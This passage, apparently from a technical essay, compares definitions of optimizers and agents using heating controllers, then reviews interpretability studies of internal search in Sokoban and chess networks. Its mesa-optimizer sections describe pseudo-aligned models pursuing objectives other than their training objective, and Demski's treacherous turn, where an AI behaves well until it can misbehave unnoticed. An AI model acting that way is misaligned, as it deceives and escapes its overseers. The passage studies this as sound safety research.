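and each halving of the chance adds one bit.

For the example room, we rank outcomes by how close the temperature is to 20 °C, and we assume that a thermostat keeps the room within half a degree of that when it is 0 °C outdoors. The calculation also requires a baseline, an assumption about what would have happened without the thermostat.

| What the heater does instead | Chance of ending within 0.5 °C | Optimization power |
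|---|---|---|
| stays off | 0 | unlimited |
| runs at a constant power, picked at random from 0 to 4 kW | 2.5% | 5.3 bits |
| switches fully on or off by a coin toss every 15 minutes | 18% | 2.5 bits |
| switches fully on or off by a coin toss every minute | 61% | 0.7 bits |
| runs at 2 kW | 100% | 0 bits |

The coin tosses do surprisingly well because they average 2 kW, the right amount of heat. With a toss every minute, the temperature's standard deviation is only about 0.6 °C.

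The thermostat behaves the same way throughout the table, so its optimization power depends on more than the thermostat itself. Comparing controllers can still be informative if the baseline stays the same. The next table uses a constant power picked at random and a thermometer accurate to 0.05 °C.

| Controller | Largest error once settled | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| heater fixed at 2 kW | 0.05 °C | 8.6 bits |
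| PID, self-tuning regulator, live or explicit MPC | 0.05 °C | 8.6 bits |
| on-off thermostat with a 1 °C band | 0.5 °C | 5.3 bits |
| proportional controller | 0.95 °C | 4.4 bits |
| learned thermostat | up to 1 °C | 4.3 bits |

In steady weather, the heater without a thermometer scores as well as the best controllers. When a window is open, it leaves the room at 10 °C and scores only 1 bit, because half of all constant settings would do at least as well. The two MPC controllers, whose models are now wrong, leave the room at 17.3 °C and score 2.9 bits. The PID controller and the self-tuning regulator bring the room back to 20 °C and still score 8.6 bits.

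The score depends on the preference ordering as much as on the baseline. In the morning example with eight heating plans, MPC picked the cheapest plan. A random choice would do that one time in eight, so MPC scores 3 bits. A thermostat set to 20 °C and switching once an hour would follow the third-cheapest plan. A random choice would do at least that well three times in eight, so the thermostat would score 1.4 bits.

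Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, raised a different problem. The definition may classify a person's liver as an optimizer for making money, because the person could not earn money without a working liver. The heater's power cable presents the same problem in the room example. Without the cable, the room would fall to 0 °C, so the measure would attribute the same result to the cable as to the thermostat.

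### Basins and targets

*The ground of optimization* applies its definition of an optimizing system to a whole physical system, in this case the room, heater and controller together. Such a system keeps returning to a few configurations, called its target set, from a larger set of starting points, called its basin of attraction. Flint considers it a mistake to ask whether the liver is the optimizer, like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

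For the room with a thermostat, the target set is the band from 19.5 to 20.5 °C. The basin contains every starting temperature, but only if it is warm enough outside. The heater can keep the room at most 40 °C warmer than the air outside, so the system fails when the outdoor temperature is below about −20 °C. With the window open, it fails just below 0 °C.

The definition excludes some things that merely stay as they are. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the target set is no smaller than the basin, and spilled water does not return. A satellite stays in its new orbit after a nudge instead of returning to the old one. A ball in a valley does qualify, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes and does so again after a push, even though it has no sensor or anything resembling a goal.

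Flint accepts this result and treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball with a robot that wants it at the bottom is a stronger case, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it. An answer in the forum thread *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* takes the same view: a system is more of an optimizer the more starting points and obstacles it can cope with. *The ground of optimization* names three properties by which systems differ:

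- Robustness is the number and size of the perturbations that the system can absorb.
- Duality is how clearly an observer can separate the part that optimizes from the part that it changes.
- Retargetability is whether a microscopic change could give the system a new target while leaving it an optimizing system.

The ball in the valley has little of any of these properties. All the heated rooms are dualistic, since the heater and its controller are separate from the air they warm. Most are also easy to retarget. Changing one number in a thermostat, a PID controller or an MPC cost function makes the room settle at 18 °C instead of 20 °C. Turning the fixed heater down from 2 to 1.8 kW has the same effect. Unlike the others, though, the fixed heater is not robust, because colder weather lowers the temperature at which the room settles.

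An adaptive controller is more robust to changes in the system it controls, but it has more parts that can fail. A neural network trained for a single temperature may be hard to retarget, because the setpoint may not be stored in any single weight. A network that receives the setpoint as an input can be retargeted by changing that input. Flint's intermediate case is a tree, whose leaves would change shape only if someone edited the DNA in all its cells.

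The definition can distinguish live MPC from its stored copy if the observer studies the computer instead of the room. Flint's essay describes a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites the current estimate while the program is running, the following steps correct it and the final answer is the same. An MPC controller with a gradient solver would recover in the same way. If someone scrambled its plan halfway through the calculation, the solver would still arrive at 1.07, 4 and 4 kW for the morning. A wrong number in the stored law would stay wrong because no later step corrects it. This difference is internal to the controller, and at the level of the room the two systems have the same basin and the same target.

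The obvious complaint against the definition is still that it includes the ball, and critics such as Vanessa Kosoy would add learning to the requirements for an agent. Flint did not intend "optimizing system" to mean "agent", and places goal-directed agents in a smaller class inside it. The drawback of this answer is that we can learn little about the controller itself from the definition. Flint also warns that the question "is X an optimizer?" may not always have an answer.

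### The intentional stance as a calculation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett treated goals as a tool for prediction. Taking the intentional stance means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, while taking the physical stance means predicting it from the laws of physics and the thing's construction. The physical stance works better for a falling stone, because a wish to reach the ground would not explain why the stone's path is a parabola.

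Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimizes. The observer records a sequence of inputs x and outputs y, starts with even odds, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_d = Σ w_d d(y | x), summed over possible devices d

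M_g = Σ w_u π_u(y | x), summed over possible utility functions u

Here d(y | x) is the probability that device d would produce the recorded outputs, and π_u(y | x) is the same probability for an agent that usually takes the best action for utility u but sometimes makes mistakes. The weights w are prior probabilities. In the general version of the theory, a description of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter descriptions have higher prior probabilities.

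Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance, and Orseau and his co-authors place it "on the knife edge" between device and agent. The device description is "below 20 °C, start heating", and the agent description is "keep the room near 20 °C". If each description takes 50 bits and predicts the heater perfectly, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is one half. If the agent description is one bit longer than the device description, the probability drops to a third, and if it is ten bits longer, to about 0.1%. Watching the thermostat for longer doesn't change these probabilities, because both descriptions predict the same actions.

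DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, but its policy network could play at a high level without the search. That network is entirely reactive, yet it is a clear case for the intentional stance, because "it wants to win at the game of go" is a short description, while a mechanical description is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights.

The other controllers fall between these cases. The PID law is a short rule, and the goal that would make its exact heater settings optimal may be complicated, so the device description probably scores higher. A self-tuning regulator can be described as an agent that is uncertain about the room, since agents in the theory can update their model of the environment. A heating policy with tens of thousands of weights resembles the AlphaGo network. Live and explicit MPC produce the same outputs from the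 same inputs, so the formula gives them the same probability.

Orseau and his co-authors tested the idea on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and the contents of the cell ahead. An agent's goal could be to reach any one of the four balloons. The scores below are negative log-likelihoods, so a lower score means a better explanation.

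| Path of the triangle | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| to the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, with 92% probability |

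The blue balloon was so hard to reach that even a roundabout route was good evidence of a goal. Another path started towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one, and the ordinary agent model explained it worse than the device model did, scoring 92.1 against 64.5 (lower is better). When the researchers allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent score fell to 30.3, making the agent model the better explanation. Similarly, the controller of a room that drops to 16 °C every night would look like a poor agent to an observer who assumes it has only one setpoint.

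The answer therefore depends on which goals and rules the observer considers, as Orseau and his co-authors acknowledge by calling the probability subjective. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, defends this relativity. He treats "agent" as a compressed description that people choose for its predictive power, and finds that different sciences need different descriptions. Control theorists need only setpoints and feedback, while cognitive scientists usually also require memory and represented goals. This explains why people disagree about whether the thermostat is an agent, and means that no experiment on the thermostat could resolve the disagreement.

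### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also start from Dennett, but they measure how much a goal helps to predict behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two forecasts of a system's actions. One assumes that the system picks among its n available actions at random, and the other that it pursues a utility function U with some degree of competence.

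To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, the researchers consider every level of expected utility that a policy could achieve. For each level they take the most random policy that achieves it, which adds as few other assumptions as possible. For a single decision in state s, these policies have the form

π_β(a | s) = e^(β U(a, s)) / Σ e^(β U(a′, s)), summed over the available actions a′

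where U(a, s) is the expected utility of action a. The number β stands for competence. At zero the policy is random, and as β grows it settles on the best action. The goal-directedness of the real policy π is then

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)]

where E_π is the average over the situations and actions that occur under π. For several decisions, the terms add up, and the utilities include later consequences.

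Suppose the room is equally likely to be slightly too cold or slightly too warm, and the controller chooses once between on and off. Calculate MEG for two utility functions, one that rewards being near 20 °C and one that rewards warmth:

| Controller | MEG for being near 20 °C | MEG for warmth |
|---|---|---|
| thermostat | 0.69 | 0 |
| thermostat that makes the wrong choice one time in five | 0.19 | 0 |
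| thermostat with its wires reversed | 0.69 | 0 |
| heater that is always on | 0 | 0.69 |

The maximum is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, because there are two actions. The reversed thermostat reaches it with a negative β. MEG measures how unlikely it is that a policy performs as it does by chance, and consistently doing the worst thing is as unlikely as consistently doing the best. MacDermott et al. note that multiplying by a sign would make such scores negative.

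A PID controller can score higher on MEG just because it has more options. If its heater has 41 settings from 0 to 4 kW, the maximum score per decision is 3.71. An adaptive controller may score no better than a fixed one if the window stays closed throughout the measurement, since MEG depends only on the situations that arise. Live and explicit MPC make the same choices, so they get the same score. No heating controller can be goal-directed towards the weather, because MEG is zero for anything the system cannot influence.

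The researchers tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent had to get from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushed it towards the edge. As the researchers mixed more random moves into a good policy, MEG fell towards zero, both when they measured it against the true reward and when they used a neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function.

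They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The policies were still optimal, but MEG for the true reward fell, because more policies do well at an easy task and success is therefore weaker evidence of a goal. MEG for the best-fitting utility stayed high, because the policies headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed towards them. The learned thermostat is similar: many switching rules earn its full reward, and a narrower target near its own switching temperature would predict its actions better.

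MEG therefore measures the evidence for a goal that the observer has thought of. The researchers acknowledge this and warn that a low score may only mean that the observer measured the wrong variables. To compute the score, the observer must also be able to run other policies in the same environment, not just watch the system.

### Every controller maximizes something

Any attempt to infer goals from behaviour faces the difficulty that every controller's behaviour maximizes some function. The simplest such function assigns 1 to whatever the controller does and 0 to everything else. The heater fixed at 2 kW maximizes −(Q − 2)², and the stored MPC law in an earlier example minimizes a similar expression. If "pursues a goal" only means "maximizes some function", then every controller pursues a goal.

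Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, has an even simpler version of the problem. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal. Zero reward is therefore consistent with the behaviour of a thermostat, a reversed thermostat and an unplugged heater.

The question becomes informative when the observer limits the functions in advance. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked which linear control laws are optimal for some quadratic cost. Take the room in continuous time, with x for the deviation from 20 °C and v for the heat above 2 kW:

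dx/dt = −0.1x + v

Let the control law be v = −Kx and the cost be the integral of qx² + v² over all future time, where q is the weight on temperature errors. The continuous version of the Riccati equation links the gain to the weight:

q = K² + 0.2K

Every positive gain is optimal for some positive weight q. For example, a gain of 2 kW per °C is optimal when q is 4.4. So an engineer who picks a positive gain by trial and error, with no cost function in mind, still gets a controller that is optimal for some cost function.

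With a negative gain of K = −0.05, however, the heater gives slightly less heat when the room is too cold. The room still settles at 20 °C, because heat leaking through the walls has a larger effect than the heater's response. For this control law to be optimal, q would have to be −0.0075, and the cost function would then reward being away from 20 °C. The room is therefore an optimizing system in Flint's sense, but its control law is not optimal for any cost function of the permitted kind.

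Kalman's general condition, for a plant with one actuator, is that the feedback must not amplify disturbances at any frequency:

|1 + L(iω)| ≥ 1 for every frequency ω

Here L describes how a signal changes on one trip around the loop, and for the example room it is K/(iω + 0.1). If the heat first has to warm a radiator whose temperature the controller doesn't measure, high-frequency signals come back almost half a cycle late. The feedback then reinforces fast disturbances, so no positive gain passes the test. A proportional controller that was optimal for some quadratic cost in the simple room isn't optimal for any such cost once the radiator is added, whatever weights the cost puts on the two temperatures. Requiring optimality for some quadratic cost does rule out some controllers, but whether a controller qualifies also depends on the plant.

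Both formal versions of the intentional stance deal with the zero reward by requiring that a goal predict behaviour. An agent that is indifferent between all actions would choose at random, so a zero reward predicts a thermostat's behaviour no better than chance, and the thermostat's MEG for that reward is exactly zero.

The utility function that assigns 1 to each observed action predicts behaviour perfectly, so a test of predictive accuracy can't rule it out. Orseau and his co-authors address this by penalising complicated goals. A utility function that lists the right heater setting for every temperature is about as long as the rule it replaces, so describing the system as an agent has no advantage over stating the rule.

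The result then depends on how heavily the observer penalizes each part of a description. An agent description doesn't need to include a planning program, because the observer calculates the best actions, whereas a device description has to include any planning in its own program. If only program length is penalized, this adds at most the length of a general planning program, however large the stored table might be. Orseau and his colleagues also considered a prior that penalizes devices for computing time. They found that this could make everything look like an agent, and suggested doubling the penalty on goals to compensate.

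MacDermott and his co-authors instead restrict what a goal may be about. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so they measure goals over other variables, such as the state of the environment. For the room, this means temperatures rather than heater settings. This restriction can fail, because anyone who knows the room equation can calculate the heater setting from two successive temperatures. A utility function that compares those temperatures can still reward particular settings, so the observer has to limit the function's form as well as its inputs.

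### Why live MPC and its copy get the same verdict

None of these remedies distinguishes live MPC from explicit MPC. Restricting or penalizing possible goals changes how well a goal explains a given set of heater settings, but the two controllers produce the same settings. An observer must therefore assign both the same purpose, optimization power, probability of agency and MEG. The same applies to an exact neural copy.

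Defenders of behavioural definitions can accept this as the correct answer. The two rooms are equally warm and use the same amount of electricity, so their occupants would have no reason to treat the controllers differently. Similarly, an opponent who concluded that AlphaGo's policy network was not trying to win, because it did no search, would predict its moves badly.

The defence is weaker when conditions change. A behavioural test that varied the electricity price would distinguish the live controller from the stored law, but a larger table with the price as an input would pass that test without searching. MacDermott and his co-authors concede that examining a system's mechanism might identify its goals more reliably in new conditions. They chose a behavioural measure partly because methods for reading the algorithms inside neural networks were still immature. That difficulty does not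 arise with a heating controller, because an engineer can read its program.

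## The mesa-optimizer definition and the test for internal search

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies and scores them with an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Live MPC meets this definition, but its stored copy does not because it doesn't search.

Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm, so it doesn't optimize anything. The optimizer was the person who searched through possible designs for one that would hold water. Hubinger and colleagues separate a system's purpose, which is what someone or something optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for. A bottle cap has only a purpose, and so does the heater fixed at 2 kW, whose setting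 someone worked out beforehand.

### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

A training process is an optimizer too, because it searches through possible parameter values for ones that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected return. The trained model need not be an optimizer. An image classifier, for example, generally does not conduct a search when it labels a picture.

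Training may also find a model that runs its own search, because searching helps with the task. Such a model is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to compare candidates is its mesa-objective. The prefix "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta". "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole model, not to a smaller agent inside it.

Nobody writes the mesa-objective down, so it can differ from the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, a planner that looks for routes to doors earns the same reward as one that looks for routes to red things. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the second planner will navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned. Evolution is a looser analogy. It selected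 human brains for passing on genes, but people use those brains to pursue other aims and sometimes decide not to have children.

The mesa-objective also differs from the behavioural objective, which an observer infers from what the system does. Every system has some trivial behavioural objective, but only a system that searches can have a mesa-objective.

### Which controllers qualify

Live MPC is an optimizer. In the morning example, it generated eight heating plans and scored them with a stored cost function. It is not a mesa-optimizer, because no training process selected it. An engineer wrote both the search and the cost function.

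Explicit MPC is neither an optimizer nor a mesa-optimizer, although it heats the room exactly as online MPC does. The solver that computed its table was an optimizer, but it finished before the controller went into service. The neural copy was fitted to examples by a base optimizer, the training process, but the two-unit version only multiplies, subtracts and clips, so it is not a mesa-optimizer. A much larger network trained on the same examples could in principle learn to solve the optimization problem, and you could not tell this from its heater settings.

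Adaptive controllers are harder to classify. A self-tuning regulator calculates the heater power from a formula, so its fast loop does not search. Its slow loop resembles a training process, because it adjusts the estimate of 1/R to reduce prediction error. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because such algorithms improve parameters in this way. If the slow loop counts as an optimizer, its objective is accurate prediction, not a warm room, and the control law it produces still does not search. Multiple-model adaptive control fits the definition more easily, because it chooses the control law whose model predicts best, which amounts to a search through policies.

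Read literally, the definition also covers the Q-learning thermostat during operation, because it compares stored scores for "on" and "off". Hubinger and colleagues seem to have intended a narrower definition. They discuss deep Q-networks, which replace the table of values with a neural network, and treat planning as something such a network might learn rather than something it already does.

Hubinger and colleagues' own example of a neural network optimizer is TreeQN, a Q-learning agent designed by Farquhar and colleagues. To estimate the value of an action, TreeQN searches a tree of possible action sequences, using a learned representation of the states they would lead to. For the heated room, a tree three steps deep would cover the same eight on-off plans that live MPC compared. Training sets the numbers TreeQN uses, but its programmers built in the tree search, so Hubinger and colleagues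 call it an optimizer "by design". Ibex-RL, the planner in the Indiana house, also combines a programmed search with a learned model and cost. Whether to call such systems mesa-optimizers is partly a matter of wording, because training shaped the scores they use but could not have produced a version that didn't search.

| Controller | Optimizer? | Mesa-optimizer? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed heater, on-off thermostat, PID, gain scheduling | no | no |
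| Self-tuning regulator | arguably, in its slow loop | no |
| Multiple-model adaptive control | yes, over control laws | no |
| Live MPC | yes, over heating plans | no |
| Explicit MPC, two-unit neural copy | no | no |
| Learned thermostat with one switching temperature | no | no |
| TreeQN, Ibex-RL | yes, by design | depends on whether a built-in search counts |
| Trained network that has learned to search | yes | yes |

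Hubinger and colleagues single out search because they worry about systems that coherently pursue an unsafe objective, including in conditions that training did not cover. They assume search gives a system enough structure to do this, but concede in a footnote that "it is unclear both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient".

The heated room example supports both doubts. A PID controller brings the temperature back to 20 °C after the weather changes or visitors arrive, and it never searches. The stored MPC law can also be rewritten as a small optimization problem that a controller solves live. That controller has candidates and an explicit objective, so it satisfies the definition, but it copes with an open window no better than the stored law does.

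### Selection and control

Demski's objection in *Selection vs Control* starts from successful controllers that do not search. The essay divides optimization into selection and control. A selection process, such as a training algorithm, can try any candidate, get feedback on it and try another, and only the final choice matters. A control process, such as the targeting system of a heat-seeking missile, takes a single path through the world. Each action changes what is possible afterwards, and the system gets no feedback on the paths it did not take. An MPC solver can compare heating from 5:00 with heating from 6:00 on the same morning, but only one of those schedules can be carried out in the room.

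This difference also explains why the thermostat's optimization power, measured in bits, ranged from zero to unlimited as the baseline changed. A selection process has a given set of candidates, so one can compare the winner with a random choice. For a control process, somebody has to choose the baseline by deciding what would have happened without the controller.

Demski objects to reserving the word "optimizer" for selection and lists systems in rough order of how agent-like they seem:

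- A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators.
- A thermostat has both, and corrects the temperature when the reading is off.
- A plant is like a very complex thermostat. It achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings, but no part of it obviously represents a target.
- A guided missile can use a simple model of the world to track its target. It probably steers by explicit formulas and not by search, though Demski is unsure about real missiles.
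- A chess program has to play each game well, so it is a control process, but it chooses its moves by examining a great many possibilities.

The missile is the most awkward case for Hubinger and colleagues' definition. It can represent its objective and part of the world, but it has no goal in their sense because it does not compare candidates. The self-tuning regulator has much the same structure, since it estimates R and uses a formula instead of a search. Demski finds a controller with an internal search clearly agent-like, but thinks that something agent-like appears earlier in the list.

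The chess program and live MPC both contain a selection process inside a control process, so there are two ways to judge them. As a selector, the MPC controller does well if it finds the plan that scores best under its model. As a controller, it does well if the real room is warm. When the window is open and the model is out of date, it finds that plan but fails to keep the room warm. Demski compares this to the difference between a map and a territory.

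The nesting can also go the other way. Engineers often find a good controller by selection, as Ziegler and Nichols did when they tried out gains. A search algorithm also has a control problem, because each evaluation takes time and it has to choose well which candidate to examine next.

Demski does not find a precise boundary between selection and control. One proposal is that selection is offline, so only the end result matters, while control is online, so every step matters. Natural selection is a counterexample, since it is clearly selection but happens in the world, with each organism's life at stake. The MIT rule is similarly mixed, because it tries out values of θ as a selection process would, but every value it tries affects the people in the room. By the end of the essay, Demski suspects that "selection" and "control" may describe two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds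 of system.

In August 2020 Demski returned to the subject in *Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control*. In the terms of the earlier essay, *Selection vs Control*, mesa-search is selection inside a trained system, and mesa-control is effective steering by a trained system that does not search. The learned thermostat is a harmless case of mesa-control. The earlier essay had already considered a harmful case, in which a system pushes the world powerfully in an unwanted direction without any internal search. Demski thought that such a system could be severely misaligned but could not plan a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well only until it can get away with behaving badly. If that is right, a test for internal search can help to rule out a planned treacherous turn, but not severe misalignment.

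### MPC as two feedback loops

In *Feedback is central to agency*, Flint draws a different boundary, between adaptive and non-adaptive systems. Flint calls a system adaptive if its behaviour responds to measurements in a way that moves it towards a target. A car that reacts to its sensors is adaptive, as are a thermostat and a PID controller, but a car that follows a fixed list of turns is not. Engineers use "adaptive" more narrowly, for systems in which a second process changes the parameters of the control law.

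Live MPC is then a "two-level adaptive system". In the outer loop, the heater changes the room and the thermometer measures the result. In the inner loop, the solver revises a plan before the heater acts, using the stored cost function to determine how to improve it. Explicit MPC has only the outer loop.

Flint's classification therefore separates live MPC from its copy, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition does, but it treats search as a special case of something thermostats already do. It also does not rank systems that search above all others. A tree has no internal search as far as anyone knows, but it regrows lost limbs, shifts its growth away from shade and sends its roots towards water, and Flint considers it more robust than any machine people have built. Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, use plants to argue that evolution can produce organisms that follow useful rules without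 trying to achieve anything.

### What would count as evidence of search

Researchers have to infer a trained network's algorithm from experiments on its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, because they cannot read the network as an engineer reads a heating controller's program.

Such an experiment could use the eight heating plans. Live MPC gave off-on-on a cost of 1.60 and on-off-on 2.30. If an experimenter overwrote the 1.60 with 5, the controller would choose on-off-on and switch the heater on at 5:00. This would establish that the controller holds several candidate plans, scores each one and acts on the scores. The same experiment is impossible on explicit MPC, which has no such numbers to overwrite.

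Evidence that a network's activations predict its future actions is much weaker. Under explicit MPC, anyone who knows the room equation can predict from a room temperature of 18 °C alone that the next three settings will be 3.10, 2.42 and 2.16 kW, even though the controller has no plan. Good experiments therefore compare predictions from the activations with predictions from the raw input or from an untrained network. They also change the activations to see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

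*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a plan from search. A plan is a sequence of future actions, whereas search means generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. A plan that demonstrably guides a network's behaviour is therefore not enough to show search, because it could be the only plan the network ever forms.

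### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of network that plays Sokoban well. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of activations for each square. The most studied version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Researchers train it by model-free reinforcement learning, without giving it a planner or a model of the game. The reward is 10 for solving a level, 1 for each box placed on a target and −0.1 for every step.

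The trained network nevertheless behaves as if it planned. Making it wait a few steps before its first move gives it more time to compute and raises its success rate by 4.7%, whereas an ordinary thermostat would gain nothing from a pause.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the network's memory. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to make predictions about a square from the memory at that square. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

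The researchers then edited these plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could take either a short or a long route. They inserted two patterns into the network's memory, the one for "never steps here" along the short route and the one for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The network then solved the level by the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. With random patterns of similar size, it did so in 28–34% of cases. In another 200 levels, which had two routes for a box, the edits succeeded in 56–81% of cases, compared with 4–32% for random patterns.

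This is strong evidence that the network represents future moves and acts on them, but the evidence that it evaluates alternatives is weaker. Bush and colleagues require a planner to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. They offer qualitative evidence that the network does this, showing examples in which the decoded plan at first followed a blocked route and then changed to a longer one that worked. Repeated local corrections could also improve a plan in this way, without any comparison of complete routes.

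Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked for a comparison between plans inside the network. Their box probe predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the activations changed a box's direction as intended in 49% of cases, or 82% when they counted any alternative direction that did not immediately ruin the level. But they found no plans represented side by side, and a probe for the value of each plan failed. The levels where extra computing time helped most were also not those where a standard search algorithm has to examine the most positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

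### Competing routes

A year later, several of the same researchers examined the network's weights and reached a different conclusion. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that 59 of the 96 channels in the network's memory record routes. A channel for "box moves right", for example, is active on the squares from which a box will be pushed right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way lowered it by 10.5%.

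The weights between these channels show how a route develops:

1. The network activates the channels next to each box and each target.
2. The activation spreads from square to square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and prefers to continue in a straight line.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation, which travels back along a dead end and erases it.
4. Where routes in different directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the others and the strongest survives.

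Step 2 contains part of a model of the game, because the weights shift the activation to the square that a push would lead to. Step 4 is the comparison that the earlier study missed. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one eliminated the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. They also made the negative activation positive to test its role in erasing dead ends. In the channels for long-term plans, this prevented the erasure in 85% of cases.

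In another experiment they loaded two unfinished routes into the memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network took the longer route when each was missing two squares, but took the shorter one when the longer was missing three and the shorter two. So the network does not measure length, even though training gives a penalty of 0.1 for every step. It normally takes short routes because they usually connect first. Its preference for them is built into the speed at which activation spreads, much as a PID controller's trade-off between speed and stability is built only into its gains.

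Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. They describe the path activations as similar to a value function, which differs harmlessly from the training reward because it leaves out the penalty for each step. Their results meet most of the standard set by the heating plans. The network holds several candidates at once, their strengths determine which one survives, and changing those strengths changes which one survives. Four other networks trained from different random starting points developed the same main mechanisms.

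Whether the objective is "explicitly represented" remains open. An MPC cost function can score any complete plan, including one that the solver has never produced. In the network, the activation on a square is closer to a running tally of the support for going that way, and nothing in the described mechanism scores a whole route. Someone who requires a separate function for scoring plans could reject the claim. It is harder to deny that the network searches, since it extends several partial routes, abandons the ones that fail and selects among the rest. The researchers cannot yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

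### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine in which a neural network suggests promising moves and a tree search follows them up and compares the results. The complete engine is therefore an optimizer by design. The network alone is a more interesting test case, because it was trained to predict which moves a search would favour. In this respect it resembles the neural copies of MPC.

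*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network without the tree search. The network is a transformer, the type used in modern language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares on the board. It plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, using a single pass through its layers for each move.

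The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. Each has one winning line: the player's move, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move, which they call the third move. They then used activation patching, which means running the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, then copying one set of activations from the altered run into the original run. If the output changes a lot, those activations carried important information.

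Patching the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, it reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged 0.55. One of the network's attention heads, the components that pass information between squares, often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Deleting that connection had a larger effect than deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

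These experiments show that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues examined one line of play per puzzle and acknowledge that they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, ran that test on 609 positions with two good continuations, each of which the network chose about half the time. Patching the square of the third move in one continuation often made the first move of the other more likely, as one would expect if the network weighs the two lines against each other. The study also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was close to the limit. Cruz cannot rule out that the network relies on sophisticated pattern matching. One reason for caution is that different attention heads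 matter for checkmates and for other tactics, whereas an ordinary tree search would treat both the same way.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines BT4, a newer network from the same project. The researchers replaced the network's layers with approximations made of simpler, more interpretable features and traced which features affected each candidate move. Different moves depended on largely parallel pathways. In one position, queen takes h7 was immediate checkmate, but the network gave it a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. The researchers traced the checkmate's low probability to features that gave too much weight to a defensive concern.

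Parallel pathways alone are weak evidence of search. The last stage of the network computes a score for every legal move from the two squares involved, so its design already favors separate assessment of each move. An image classifier likewise computes a score for every label, and Hubinger and colleagues do not count that as optimization. The pathways would be stronger evidence if they followed each move through the opponent's replies and compared the resulting positions.

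### Right answers that the network discards

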